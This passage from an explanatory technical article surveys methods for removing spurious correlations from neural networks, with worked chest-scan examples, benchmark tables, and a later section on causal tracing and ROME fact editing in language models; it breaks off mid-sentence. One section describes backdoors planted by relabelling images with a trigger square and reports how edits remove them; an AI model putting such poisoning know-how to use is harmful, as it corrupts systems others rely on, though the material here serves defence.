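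In the balanced set, half the patients have a token whether they are ill or not, so the token's weight becomes ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The shadow still appears in 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, so its weight doesn't change. (With a random choice of 80 scans per group, the token's weight would be close to zero instead of exactly zero.)

In results that Kirichenko and colleagues compiled in 2022, DFR roughly matched group DRO's worst-group accuracy on four standard benchmarks while using group labels only for the validation data.

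| Dataset | Spurious feature | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Negation | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Identities mentioned | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

DFR lowered average accuracy by between 0.7 and 4.9 points, as one would expect when a network gives up a feature that usually helps.

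DFR can only reweight features that reach the last layer. Image networks often classify objects by texture where people would use shape. Retraining the last layer on images without their usual textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They fit the new classifier to features from every layer and report significantly better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

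### Removing a direction from the activations

An engineer can erase the token from the activations instead of giving it no weight. The Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) methods, which Delzer and Bender review, represent the unwanted feature as a direction v in the activations of one layer. To find v, the engineer labels some scans by whether they contain a token and computes how each activation varies with that label.

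The scans used to compute the direction should all have the same diagnosis. Across the invented data, token and shadow have a correlation of 0.72, so using every scan would give a direction made of 1 part token and 0.72 parts shadow. Removing that direction would also remove information about the lungs. Among patients with pneumonia, token and shadow are unrelated, so the direction contains only the token.

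Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) then inserts this step into the network:

h(a) = a − v(v · a) + v(v · z)

Here a denotes the scan's activations, v has length 1, and z is the average activation of scans without a token. The formula sets the token component of every scan to its average over scans without a token.

That can leave the network worse than before. In the example, the projection sets T to −1 on every scan, so the log-odds become 2.20S − 2.94. These are negative with or without a shadow, so the network calls every patient healthy. Refitting the last layer fixes this, even on the original biased scans, because T no longer varies and only the shadow is useful. Delzer and Bender say that whether retraining is needed depends on how the feature is distributed in the training data. They warn against retraining the earlier layers, which might encode the token in a new direction.

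Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) leaves the activations alone and retrains the network with an extra penalty, in its basic form

λ × (gradient of the output with respect to a, multiplied by v)²

This penalises the network for changing its output when the activations move slightly in the token's direction. Like any gradient, it can miss effects that appear only with larger changes. In Bender and colleagues' tests, RR-ClArC was the only method to beat CFKD on any dataset, scoring 81.3% on the tissue slides.

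Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, found the same problem with removal in networks whose internal variables have names. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image for concepts such as "beach" or "hooked seabird beak", then computes its answer from those scores alone. A person can delete the concepts that shouldn't matter. When six people did this for a model trained on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 25.8% to 13.9% on average. Ordinary retraining afterwards raised it to only 33.2%, partly because the model began using replacements such as "water" and "bamboo".

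The CBDebug method uses the deleted concepts to reweight the training data. It makes a copy of the data with the labels shuffled, which breaks any link between labels and concepts. A classifier then estimates the probability η that a combination of label and concept scores comes from the shuffled copy, and each image gets the weight η/(1 − η). Shuffling the invented scans would leave about 800 in each group, so a scan with pneumonia but no token would get a weight of 800/80 = 10, and one with both would get 800/1,520 ≈ 0.53. All four groups then have equal total weight, as in DFR, but the method also works with many concepts and continuous scores. CBDebug also adds images made by mixing an unwanted concept into a training image without changing its label, then retrains the model.

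Worst-group accuracy rose to 51.9%, with a standard deviation of 16 points across sessions. Reweighting alone did about as well, at 55.6%. In a different type of model, which has many more concepts that can replace the deleted ones, deletion raised worst-group accuracy from 71.9% to 74.4%, and CBDebug raised it to 79.4%.

### Rewriting one layer

An engineer can also change the weights that respond to the unwanted feature. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, start from an image that contains the feature and a cleaned copy of it. Their method treats a layer as a kind of lookup table, in which the weights W turn an incoming activation, the key, into an outgoing one, the value. The edit makes the key from the original image produce the value from the cleaned copy:

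W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Here k\* is the key to be changed, C summarises the keys from other images, and Λ is a vector chosen to bring the new value as close as possible to the clean one. The factor C⁻¹ steers the edit away from those other keys, to limit its effect on the model's answers for those images.

Earlier methods of this type usually edited the last convolutional layer. Yang and colleagues choose the layer using Integrated Gradients, following a path from the image with the feature to the cleaned copy. The credit that Integrated Gradients assigns within each layer adds up to the difference between the network's outputs for the two images, so the layers can be compared. The method changes the layer where this credit best matches the direction of the edit, and repeats the process until the two outputs are close enough or accuracy has dropped too far.

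They tested the method on backdoors and on planted patterns that accompanied one class. For the patterns, they measured how much more accurate the network was on images of that class with the pattern than without it.

| Test | Before | Ordinary retraining, 20 cleaned images | Edit, 1 cleaned image | Edit, 20 cleaned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor success, CIFAR-10 | 99.9% | 13.2% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
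| Backdoor success, ImageNet | 87.2% | 21.9% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Advantage from pattern, CIFAR-10 (points) | 5.6 | 10.7 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Advantage from pattern, ImageNet (points) | 10.4 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 2.1 |

With 20 cleaned images, overall accuracy fell by at most about 0.2 points. P-ClArC also nearly closed the gap on CIFAR-10, but it did so by making the network misclassify more than 80% of the images in the affected class, with or without the pattern. That looks like the failure in the example, where the network classifies everyone as healthy.

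The most realistic test used photographs of skin lesions, in which coloured patches appear only beside benign ones. The network recognised 87.5% of benign lesions with a patch and 61.5% of those without. After an edit based on ten images with the patch removed by hand, it recognised 62.5% and 61.0%. The dangerous mistake would be to call a malignant lesion benign because of a patch, so adding patches to malignant lesions would be a more direct test.

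### Subtracting the unwanted effect

A correction can also wait until the network gives its answer. Vares and Johnson describe a method that Tang, Huang and Zhang published in 2020 for data in which some classes are rare. Training algorithms commonly use momentum, which means that each adjustment to the weights carries over part of the previous ones. Common classes produce most of the adjustments, so momentum can tilt the network towards them. The method treats momentum as a confounder during training and removes its harmful effect from the output afterwards. What remains is the total direct effect (TDE):

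TDE = Y(x, m) − Y(x₀, m)

The first term is the network's output for image x, including the unwanted influence m. The second is its output when an uninformative input x₀ replaces the image but m stays the same. Suppose a photograph of a rare bird scores 2.5 for the rare species and 3.0 for a common one, and the unwanted influence accounts for 0.5 of the rare species' score and 2.0 of the common one's. Subtracting the influence leaves 2.0 for the rare species and 1.0 for the common one, so the prediction changes from the common species to the rare one.

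For the chest scans, an engineer could blank out the lungs, keep the token and subtract the resulting 2.94T. This works because the two contributions add up. Kirichenko and colleagues found that outputs on Waterbirds are also close to a sum of one part for the bird and one for the background, but other networks may combine features differently. Scans without lungs also never occur in use, so the network's output for them may not measure the token's ordinary effect.

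### Correlations planted by an attacker

A backdoor is a spurious correlation that an attacker creates on purpose. When the attacker adds a white square to some training images and relabels them, the decision to tamper with an image causes both the square and the label. This decision is therefore a confounder, as the hospital is for tokens and pneumonia.

Pearl's adjustment formula doesn't help here, however. It compares images with and without the square separately among tampered and untampered images, but no untampered image has the square, so one of the proportions in the formula is undefined. The attacker has also left no record of which images were changed, so deconfounded training, a method for learning the link between image and label without the confounder's contribution, has to estimate this from the data. For example, engineers can train a first network only briefly. If the trigger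 is easier to learn than the objects, that network will learn little else, and engineers can then train a second network with a penalty for sharing information with the first. But if some objects are easier to learn than the trigger, the penalty will also suppress useful features.

Removing a backdoor doesn't have to involve the trade-off that comes with the token, because ordinary images don't contain the trigger and the network loses nothing by ignoring it. But methods designed for ordinary spurious correlations may not work on backdoors. DFR, for example, did poorly in the tests of SODA.

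Adversarial examples are harder to treat as a planted correlation, because the attacker chooses a new change for each image after training, so there is no single trigger to label. CausalAdv nevertheless uses a causal graph to attribute the network's vulnerability to these attacks to spurious correlations. Vares and Johnson say it trains the network so that the distributions for natural and attacked images match. Its developers tested it against several standard attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three sets of small images. Vares and Johnson list the limited large-scale evaluation as its main weakness.

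### What each method takes for granted

Most of these methods use causal language without a structural causal model (SCM) of the data. Each still depends on an assumption about causes.

| Method | Main assumption | Causal model used |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten examples | Writers change everything that determines the label and nothing else | None; causal language only |
| CFKD | The teacher can recognise the core feature, and the generator can change features separately | None of the data; interventions on the network's input |
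| Group DRO | New places mix the same groups in different proportions | None |
| DFR | As for group DRO, and the core feature reaches the last layer | None |
| ClArC | The unwanted feature is a single direction, roughly perpendicular to the core features | None of the data; P-ClArC intervenes on activations |
| CBDebug | The deleted concepts are confounders, and their scores measure them well | Confounding, but no full SCM |
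| Rewriting one layer | The cleaned copy differs only in the unwanted feature | None of the data; compares two versions of an input |
| Subtraction (TDE) | The unwanted effect can be estimated separately | A causal account of training, with momentum as a confounder |
| CausalAdv | The graph correctly separates causal from non-causal features | A causal graph of the data |

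## Why do these corrections often fail?

Correction methods have succeeded mostly on datasets with many labelled exceptions to the spurious correlation. Engineers with a flawed medical network may have only a handful of exceptions, and these may be unlabelled. Delzer and Bender tested five methods (DFR, group DRO, CFKD and two forms of ClArC) under conditions closer to these.

### Eight exceptions among 800 images

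Delzer and Bender used five image datasets. For the follicles, they kept the natural correlation with size. For the other four, they set the strength of the correlation and made two versions of each dataset. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature matches the label in 98% of images. In the asymmetric version, 98% of one class lacks the feature, while half of the other class has it. Each version has 800 training images and 200 validation images, which leaves only 8 training images and 2 validation images in each of the smallest groups. The smallest follicle group has 93 training images.

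Every method started from the same flawed network. Each cell in the table gives the average accuracy across the four groups, then the worst-group accuracy, both in per cent. Methods that need group labels received the true ones.

| Dataset (spurious feature) | No correction | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
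| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling (watermark), symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond hair (gender), symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
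| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Tumour slides (hospital's colours), symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Tumour slides, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles (size) | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

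CFKD had the highest average accuracy in six of the nine rows. Its mean over all nine was 84.1%, compared with 78.9% for RR-ClArC and 64.7% without correction. Its lead over RR-ClArC was smaller in worst-group accuracy, 63.4% to 60.5%.

CFKD had a large advantage because its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, while the other methods had only eight examples of each rare group. DFR also had to reuse training images, although it works best with images the network has not trained on. Bender helped invent CFKD, and several of these figures match those in the 2025 CFKD paper, which Delzer co-wrote, so the matching figures are not independent confirmation.

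On the asymmetric tumour slides, CFKD left average accuracy unchanged and lowered accuracy on the worst group. RR-ClArC did no better than plain training on average. Delzer and Bender inspected CFKD's altered slides but could not find the cause. On the symmetric hair data, every method except CFKD gained less than 2 points on average. Gender shows in many facial features, so it is harder to isolate than a watermark.

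### Somebody has to label the groups

DFR, group DRO and ClArC all require labels showing which images contain the spurious feature. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain these labels with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). For each image, this method maps what supported the network's answer. It then links images with similar maps and looks for clusters. Ideally, faces the network classified by the watermark would form one cluster, and faces it classified by the mouth would form another.

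This worked well only for the squares. In the symmetric version, 3 of the 1,000 labels were wrong. But only 6 of the 30 unsmiling faces that SpRAy assigned to the group with a bold watermark belonged there. For the hair data, the clusters often reflected background colour instead of gender. On some tumour slides, a black bar across the image interfered with clustering by colour. The background colour and the black bar could be further shortcuts, but the researchers had no labels to check this.

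Standard clustering algorithms almost never produced usable groups, so the researchers drew most of the clusters by hand on a plot. They already knew which feature they were looking for, and an engineer without that knowledge would probably do worse.

Four of the nine datasets yielded no usable labels. The next table gives means over the other five, again with average accuracy first and worst-group accuracy second.

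| Method | True labels | SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | 69.6 / 44.0 | 65.7 / 38.6 |
| Group DRO | 71.0 / 51.2 | 70.2 / 48.7 |
| P-ClArC | 77.6 / 52.0 | 74.3 / 41.1 |
| RR-ClArC | 79.1 / 57.8 | 75.8 / 48.4 |

Average accuracy fell by less than 4 points for every method, but worst-group accuracy fell by 9 to 11 points for the two ClArC methods. CFKD, which needs no group labels, had a mean average accuracy of 85.0% and a mean worst-group accuracy of 64.1% across these five datasets.

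### Two images cannot choose a setting

Most of these methods have settings that an engineer must choose by trial. P-ClArC has 13 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 156 possible combinations of layer, class, type of direction and way of summarising the activations. Delzer and Bender kept the combination with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images.

If a corrected network is right on 60% of a rare group, its measured accuracy on two validation images from that group will be 0% with probability 0.16, 50% with probability 0.48 and 100% with probability 0.36. The standard deviation is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 2) ≈ 0.35, or 35 percentage points. In the symmetric datasets, two of the four groups are this small, so a single rare image can move the average accuracy across groups by 12.5 points. That average has a standard deviation of about 12 points, which is larger than most of the differences between methods.

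Trying many settings makes matters worse, because the search rewards luck. A network that is right on 30% of each rare group has a probability of 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008 of classifying all four rare validation images correctly. Among 156 such networks, the probability that at least one does so is about 72%, if their mistakes are independent. A much better network, right on 70% of each rare group, has only a 24% chance of a perfect score. (Real settings tend to make similar mistakes, so these figures are only a rough guide.)

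The results show clear signs of this problem. On the symmetric squares data, RR-ClArC reached 79.6% with true labels and 86.8% with SpRAy labels, although the two sets of labels were almost identical. On the symmetric smiling data, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 4.8% with true labels and 40.8% with the much poorer SpRAy labels. These results do not show that bad labels help.

Selection on the validation images sometimes missed better networks. On the smiling data with SpRAy labels, the network selected for RR-ClArC had an average accuracy of 57.0%, while another of the top 20 candidates would have roughly matched the 68.7% obtained with true labels. On the follicle data, the network selected for P-ClArC reached 76.6%, and changing only the type of direction would have given 81.1%.

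Delzer and Bender think group DRO gave steadier results because it had few settings to search. CFKD avoids the problem by choosing the network whose altered images most often satisfy the teacher. This moves the difficulty to the teacher, who has to judge images correctly even when they come from rare groups.

### Memorised exceptions

Eight images are few enough for a network to memorise. On the symmetric squares, the uncorrected network correctly classified every training image, including the exceptions, but only 1.8% of the test images in the worst group.

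Memorisation also weakened DFR, as it had group DRO on the celebrity photographs. DFR's balanced set had only 32 images for every dataset except the follicles. In most cases, the flawed network already classified all 32 correctly, so further training changed very little. On the follicles, the network classified only 81.6% of the 372 balanced images correctly, so DFR had more to correct and made its largest gain, 10.2 points.

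The number of exceptions can matter more than their share of the training data. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 images, or 1.2% of the training data, by the counts in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023). That share is close to the 1% in Delzer and Bender's datasets, but the Waterbirds group has seven times as many images. DFR worked well on Waterbirds in tests by Kirichenko and colleagues, and Alavi got similar results in *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026).

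Pretraining may also explain the difference. Alavi's Waterbirds network was pretrained on ImageNet, whereas Delzer and Bender's started from random weights and may never have learned the core features that DFR relies on. In another experiment, Alavi trained a network from random weights on photographs of cats and dogs with four planted shortcuts. Its worst-group accuracy was only 19.0% after retraining the last layer on edited images, compared with 71.3% after retraining the whole network on such images. For a pretrained network and bird photographs, the corresponding accuracies were 95.7% and 98.2%.

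### Correcting one feature of several

Delzer and Bender considered one spurious feature at a time, but real images usually contain several. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) argue that reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another.

"A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma" reports that many ImageNet training photographs of cartons contain a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to every test image reduced a standard network's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. A network trained on images with altered textures, to discourage it from relying on texture, gained 52 points on cartons with the watermark added. By this measure, the texture correction increased reliance on watermarks.

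This comparison is weak evidence, however, because ImageNet has only 50 validation images of cartons, so the difference between 40 and 52 points is six images. Judging by the drop in overall accuracy, the texture-trained network relied on the watermark less, losing 17.3 points instead of 26.7.

The researchers also built a more controlled test, UrbanCars. They pasted cars onto urban or country backgrounds, next to an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of training images. For each feature, the researchers measured the gap, which is how far accuracy drops when only that feature is misleading. Alavi used this test on Just Train Twice, a method that trains a second network with extra weight on the images the first network got wrong. The method closed the gap for backgrounds but widened the gap for objects to 16.4 points.

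Alavi also shows that a gap can widen even if the network doesn't rely more on the other feature. In the invented chest scan example, the network's log-odds of pneumonia are 2.94T + 2.20S. If the scans also have a black border that matches the diagnosis in 85% of cases, and the border is independent of the token and shadow among patients with the same diagnosis, its weight is ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. For patients whose lung shadow matches their diagnosis, the table gives the total evidence for the right answer, which is negative when the network is wrong.

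| Misleading features | No correction | Border corrected | Token corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.87 | 5.14 | 3.93 |
| Token only | 0.99 | −0.74 | 3.93 |
| Border only | 3.41 | 5.14 | 0.47 |
| Token and border | −2.47 | −0.74 | 0.47 |

When only the token is misleading, the border happens to support the correct answer, and together with the shadow it outweighs the token. Correcting the border removes that support, so the network now misclassifies these patients, although the token's weight has not changed. Correcting the token instead lets the network classify all four groups correctly, because the shadow outweighs the border. An engineer therefore may not have to correct every shortcut, but should start with the strongest.

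Alavi proves that, for models of this kind, correcting another feature never lowers worst-group accuracy. The proof also shows that the correction makes the network wrong on a group exactly when the feature supported the right answer there and the total evidence was positive but no greater than the feature's weight.

Deep networks behaved similarly in Alavi's tests, although they are not simple sums. In bird photographs with two shortcuts, a background and a watermark, correcting the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Correcting the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% after correcting the background, to 85.8% after correcting the watermark, and to 98.2% after correcting both.

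Worst-group accuracy can improve while some patients get worse answers, so engineers should report the accuracy of every group. But these groups cover only the features engineers know about. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that a network that avoids the known shortcuts may have switched to unknown ones. *MiMu* (2025) presents a method for reducing several shortcuts at once, but acknowledges that the effects of their interactions are still unknown.

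Mistakes in edited images can undo a correction. In the example, suppose an engineer corrects the token by retraining on altered scans, but some alterations also reverse the lung shadow without changing the label. If more than 1 in 16 altered scans has this fault, the shadow matches the label less than 85% of the time, and the border outweighs it again. In Alavi's bird photographs, when only the background was corrected, a 5% rate of such faults reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%.

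### Directions that capture the wrong thing

ClArC works only if the direction it finds in the activations represents the unwanted feature. Researchers usually check this by testing how accurately a detector based on the direction recognises the feature. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, found that a detector can pass this check by recognising something else.

Researchers trained detectors for 148 kinds of object, such as horses, using the activations of an image network. For each object, they then collected images that the detector had wrongly identified as containing it, and trained a second detector to recognise those images. The second horse detector, for example, was trained without any images of horses. The second detectors still recognised the original objects with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the first. The directions used by the two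 detectors for each object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, on a scale where identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0. By comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, scored only 0.44.

This experiment probably exaggerates the problem. The first detector selected the second one's training images, so the two detectors were likely to be similar, and some of those images may have shown animals that look like horses. Replacing the backgrounds with random images is a more direct test. It reduced the standard detectors' accuracy from 83% to 55%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Detectors trained to match the object's outline were less accurate to begin with, but their accuracy fell only from 63% to 59%.

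A small example shows what a misaligned direction does to a repair. Suppose a network stores the lung shadow and the token as two separate numbers, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. The token's true direction is (0, 1), but the engineer's estimate is v = (0.6, 0.8), perhaps because the labelled scans with tokens also tended to show shadows. Removing the component along v turns each scan's activations a into a − v(v · a):

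- A shadow alone, (1, 0), becomes (0.64, −0.48).
- A token alone, (0, 1), becomes (−0.48, 0.36).

Both results lie on the same line, so later layers receive only one number, 0.8 × shadow − 0.6 × token. The repair weakens the shadow's signal by 20% and leaves 60% of the token's signal, with its sign reversed. A scan with both features now scores 0.2 and a scan with neither scores 0, so a little noise could make the two hard to tell apart.

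Even a perfect estimate would not solve the problem if the network stored the two features at this angle. If the shadow's direction were (1, 0) and the token's true direction were (0.6, 0.8), the projection would remove the token completely but also weaken the shadow by 20%. P-ClArC therefore needs the two directions to be roughly perpendicular.

Choosing which layer to correct is also difficult. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) use a form of activation patching that replaces the activations at a visual cue's location with those from a copy of the image without the cue. This can undo most of the cue's effect on the answer in early layers, but may undo little in later layers because the cue's influence has spread elsewhere. ClArC is not limited to one location, but its results also depend on the layer. In Delzer and Bender's tests, P-ClArC worked best at layer 1 for the squares,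 layer 4 for the symmetric hair data and layer 6 for the asymmetric hair data, even though both hair datasets have the same spurious feature.

### What more data would change

More images of the same kind would make validation more reliable and memorisation harder. To measure a group's accuracy with a standard deviation of 5 points, an engineer needs about 100 images from it. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the validation set needs about 10,000 images, and someone has to find the exceptions among them.

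A larger dataset does not necessarily produce a better direction. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that standard detectors improved as the number of training examples increased from 10 to 250, but directions calculated as the difference between two averages did not. Delzer and Bender usually got their best results with directions calculated this second way. If 99 of 100 examples share a misleading background, the one exception barely moves the average, and collecting 10,000 examples in the same proportions would not change that.

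Collecting more data is also a slow way to separate several shortcuts. If four features each match the label 95% of the time, independently of one another, all four mismatch it in only one image in 160,000. Alavi's cat and dog dataset had four such shortcuts and 8,000 training images, and DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 43.6% on it. Editing the images to vary all four features raised this to about 71%, because edits can create combinations that almost never occur in the data.

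More scans from the same two hospitals still cannot show which feature is spurious, and if the token always matches the diagnosis, there are no exceptions to collect. Scans from a different source can be far more useful. At a hospital that places tokens at random and where half the patients have pneumonia, 200 scans would supply about 50 for each combination of token and diagnosis. With the proportions in Delzer and Bender's symmetric datasets, it would take 5,000 scans to get at least that many for every combination.

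## Can causal localisation guide repairs to language models?

CARE's causal scores did little for large image networks, and language models are even larger. Researchers can still patch activations in a language model as easily as in any other network, and their best-known attempt to use the results for repairs focuses on facts the model has learned. A model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" must store that association somewhere in its weights. If the association were wrong, an engineer who knew where it was stored might be able to correct it without retraining the model.

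### Tracing a fact

In the usual kind of language model, each word of the text has a list of numbers called its hidden state. Every layer adds two things to the state of word i:

h(i, layer l) = h(i, layer l − 1) + attention + MLP

Attention adds information from earlier words to each word's state. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small network that processes each word's state separately. The model computes its prediction of the next word from the last word's final state.

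Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that runs the model three times:

1. **Clean run.** The model completes the prompt normally, and the researchers record every hidden state.
2. **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the initial states of the words "Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer.
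3. **Corrupted run with one state restored.** They keep the noise but put back a single hidden state from the clean run, then let the later layers continue.

They compare the probability P of the right answer across the runs:

- total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)
- indirect effect of a state = P(corrupted, state restored) − P(corrupted)

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.90 in the clean run, 0.01 in the corrupted run and 0.41 after restoring one state. The total effect is 0.89, and that state's indirect effect is 0.40.

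Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last word of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. MLP contributions at that word recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. States near the end of the network also had large effects at the last word of the prompt, but this is expected because the model predicts its answer from that position.

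Meng and colleagues also restored states while holding the later MLPs at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, which suggests that they had acted through those MLPs. The team concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the subject's last word, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

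### Rewriting the fact

Their repair method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes one weight matrix W in one of these MLPs. It uses the formula that Yang and colleagues later applied to image networks:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The key k\* represents the subject. ROME obtains it by averaging the MLP's internal activations at the subject's last word over 50 prompts with short random openings. The value v\* represents the new fact. ROME uses gradient descent to find an MLP output that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*.

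The matrix C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces. Suppose each key has only two numbers and ordinary keys nearly always point along (1, 0), so that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the new key is (1, 1), the edit changes the output for an ordinary key (1, 0) by about 1% as much as it changes the output for the new key. Without the factor C⁻¹, the figure would be 50%.

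On a standard test of 10,000 edits, GPT-2 XL gave the requested answer 99.8% of the time after ROME's edits. On a harder test with false facts, Meng and colleagues report that ROME's edits carried over to rephrased prompts and did not change answers about other subjects, while rival methods did poorly on one or the other. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) later applied the method to Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer.

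Meng and colleagues took the success of these edits as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts. Supporting that inference requires comparing these edits with edits made elsewhere in the model.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) made this comparison one fact at a time, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. ROME edits layer 6 of this model by default, but tracing placed many of the facts in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If location mattered, edits at layer 6 should have worked best for the facts that tracing found there.

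They edited each fact separately at nine different layers. To score an edit, they divided the rise in the new answer's probability by the largest rise possible. At layer 6, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. They then measured how much of the variation in scores each factor could explain:

| Information used to predict the score | Share of variation explained |
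|---|---|
| Which layer was edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures alone are weaker evidence against causal tracing than they seem. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation presumably came from failures at the last layer, leaving little other variation for tracing to predict.

Other experiments in the paper gave tracing more chance to help. Hase and colleagues tried four further tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, and three other editing methods, two of which fine-tune either one layer or five while limiting how far each weight can change. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and the tracing effect added at most 3.2%. Tracing contributed most clearly, adding about 3%, when they fine-tuned the model to give the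 right answer despite noise in the subject. This task closely resembles tracing and has little practical use. The results were similar with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset and with a localisation method that sets activations to zero.

Both papers' measurements can be right, because each layer adds to a running total. Suppose the model answers "Spain" when the total evidence for Spain over Sweden is positive, and that layer 18 contributes +6 and the other layers contribute nothing. Tracing correctly identifies layer 18. An edit that makes layer 6 contribute −10 brings the total to −4, so the model answers "Sweden" even though layer 18 still contributes +6. Tracing measures which states carry the fact, but whether an edit succeeds depends on whether the edited weights can outweigh those states' contribution.

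Hase and colleagues hypothesise this kind of overriding: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They see a problem with the hypothesis, because later layers need the right information from earlier ones, and they cite evidence that rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages the model. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle MLP could store any fact, and they cite evidence that rearranging layers changes little.

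Overriding an association may leave the old one in the weights, much as CARE could mask a defect in the convolutional layers by changing the dense ones. ROME's edit also depends on a key produced by the subject's name. A question that describes the Space Needle without naming it might not produce that key, and the model could then give the old answer.

Tracing did help to find which word to edit. ROME works better on average at the subject's last word than at other words, as tracing had suggested. But engineers can apparently choose a layer without tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements in GPT-2 XL and, in a smaller test, Llama-2-7B, skipped tracing and used the editing software's default layer. It did not compare layers, so it doesn't test Hase and colleagues' conclusion on Llama-2-7B. Hase and colleagues warn that their results cover only short English statements of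 fact and may not hold for models larger than GPT-J.

### Backups that start working when a part fails

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the indirect effect activation patching measures for a component includes its interactions with other components. A component whose importance depends on others can therefore look irrelevant or more important than it is.

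The two detectors of a hospital's token that back each other up illustrate both errors. Each looks irrelevant when an engineer removes it alone. But switching on either in a scan without a token has an effect of 1, so their separate effects add up to 2 although the total effect is only 1. If the output required both detectors, removing either would change the output from 1 to 0, while switching on only one would have no effect.

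Some components of a language model do little until another component fails, then compensate for it, which researchers call self-repair. The best-documented case is in GPT-2 small. When the model is given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help it predict "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the model's margin, its score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Removing the three heads lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads compensated for most of the loss, and their direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three main heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

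Conditional co-ablation, published in July 2026, finds such backups by testing every head under two conditions. For a known set of main heads S and a candidate head u:

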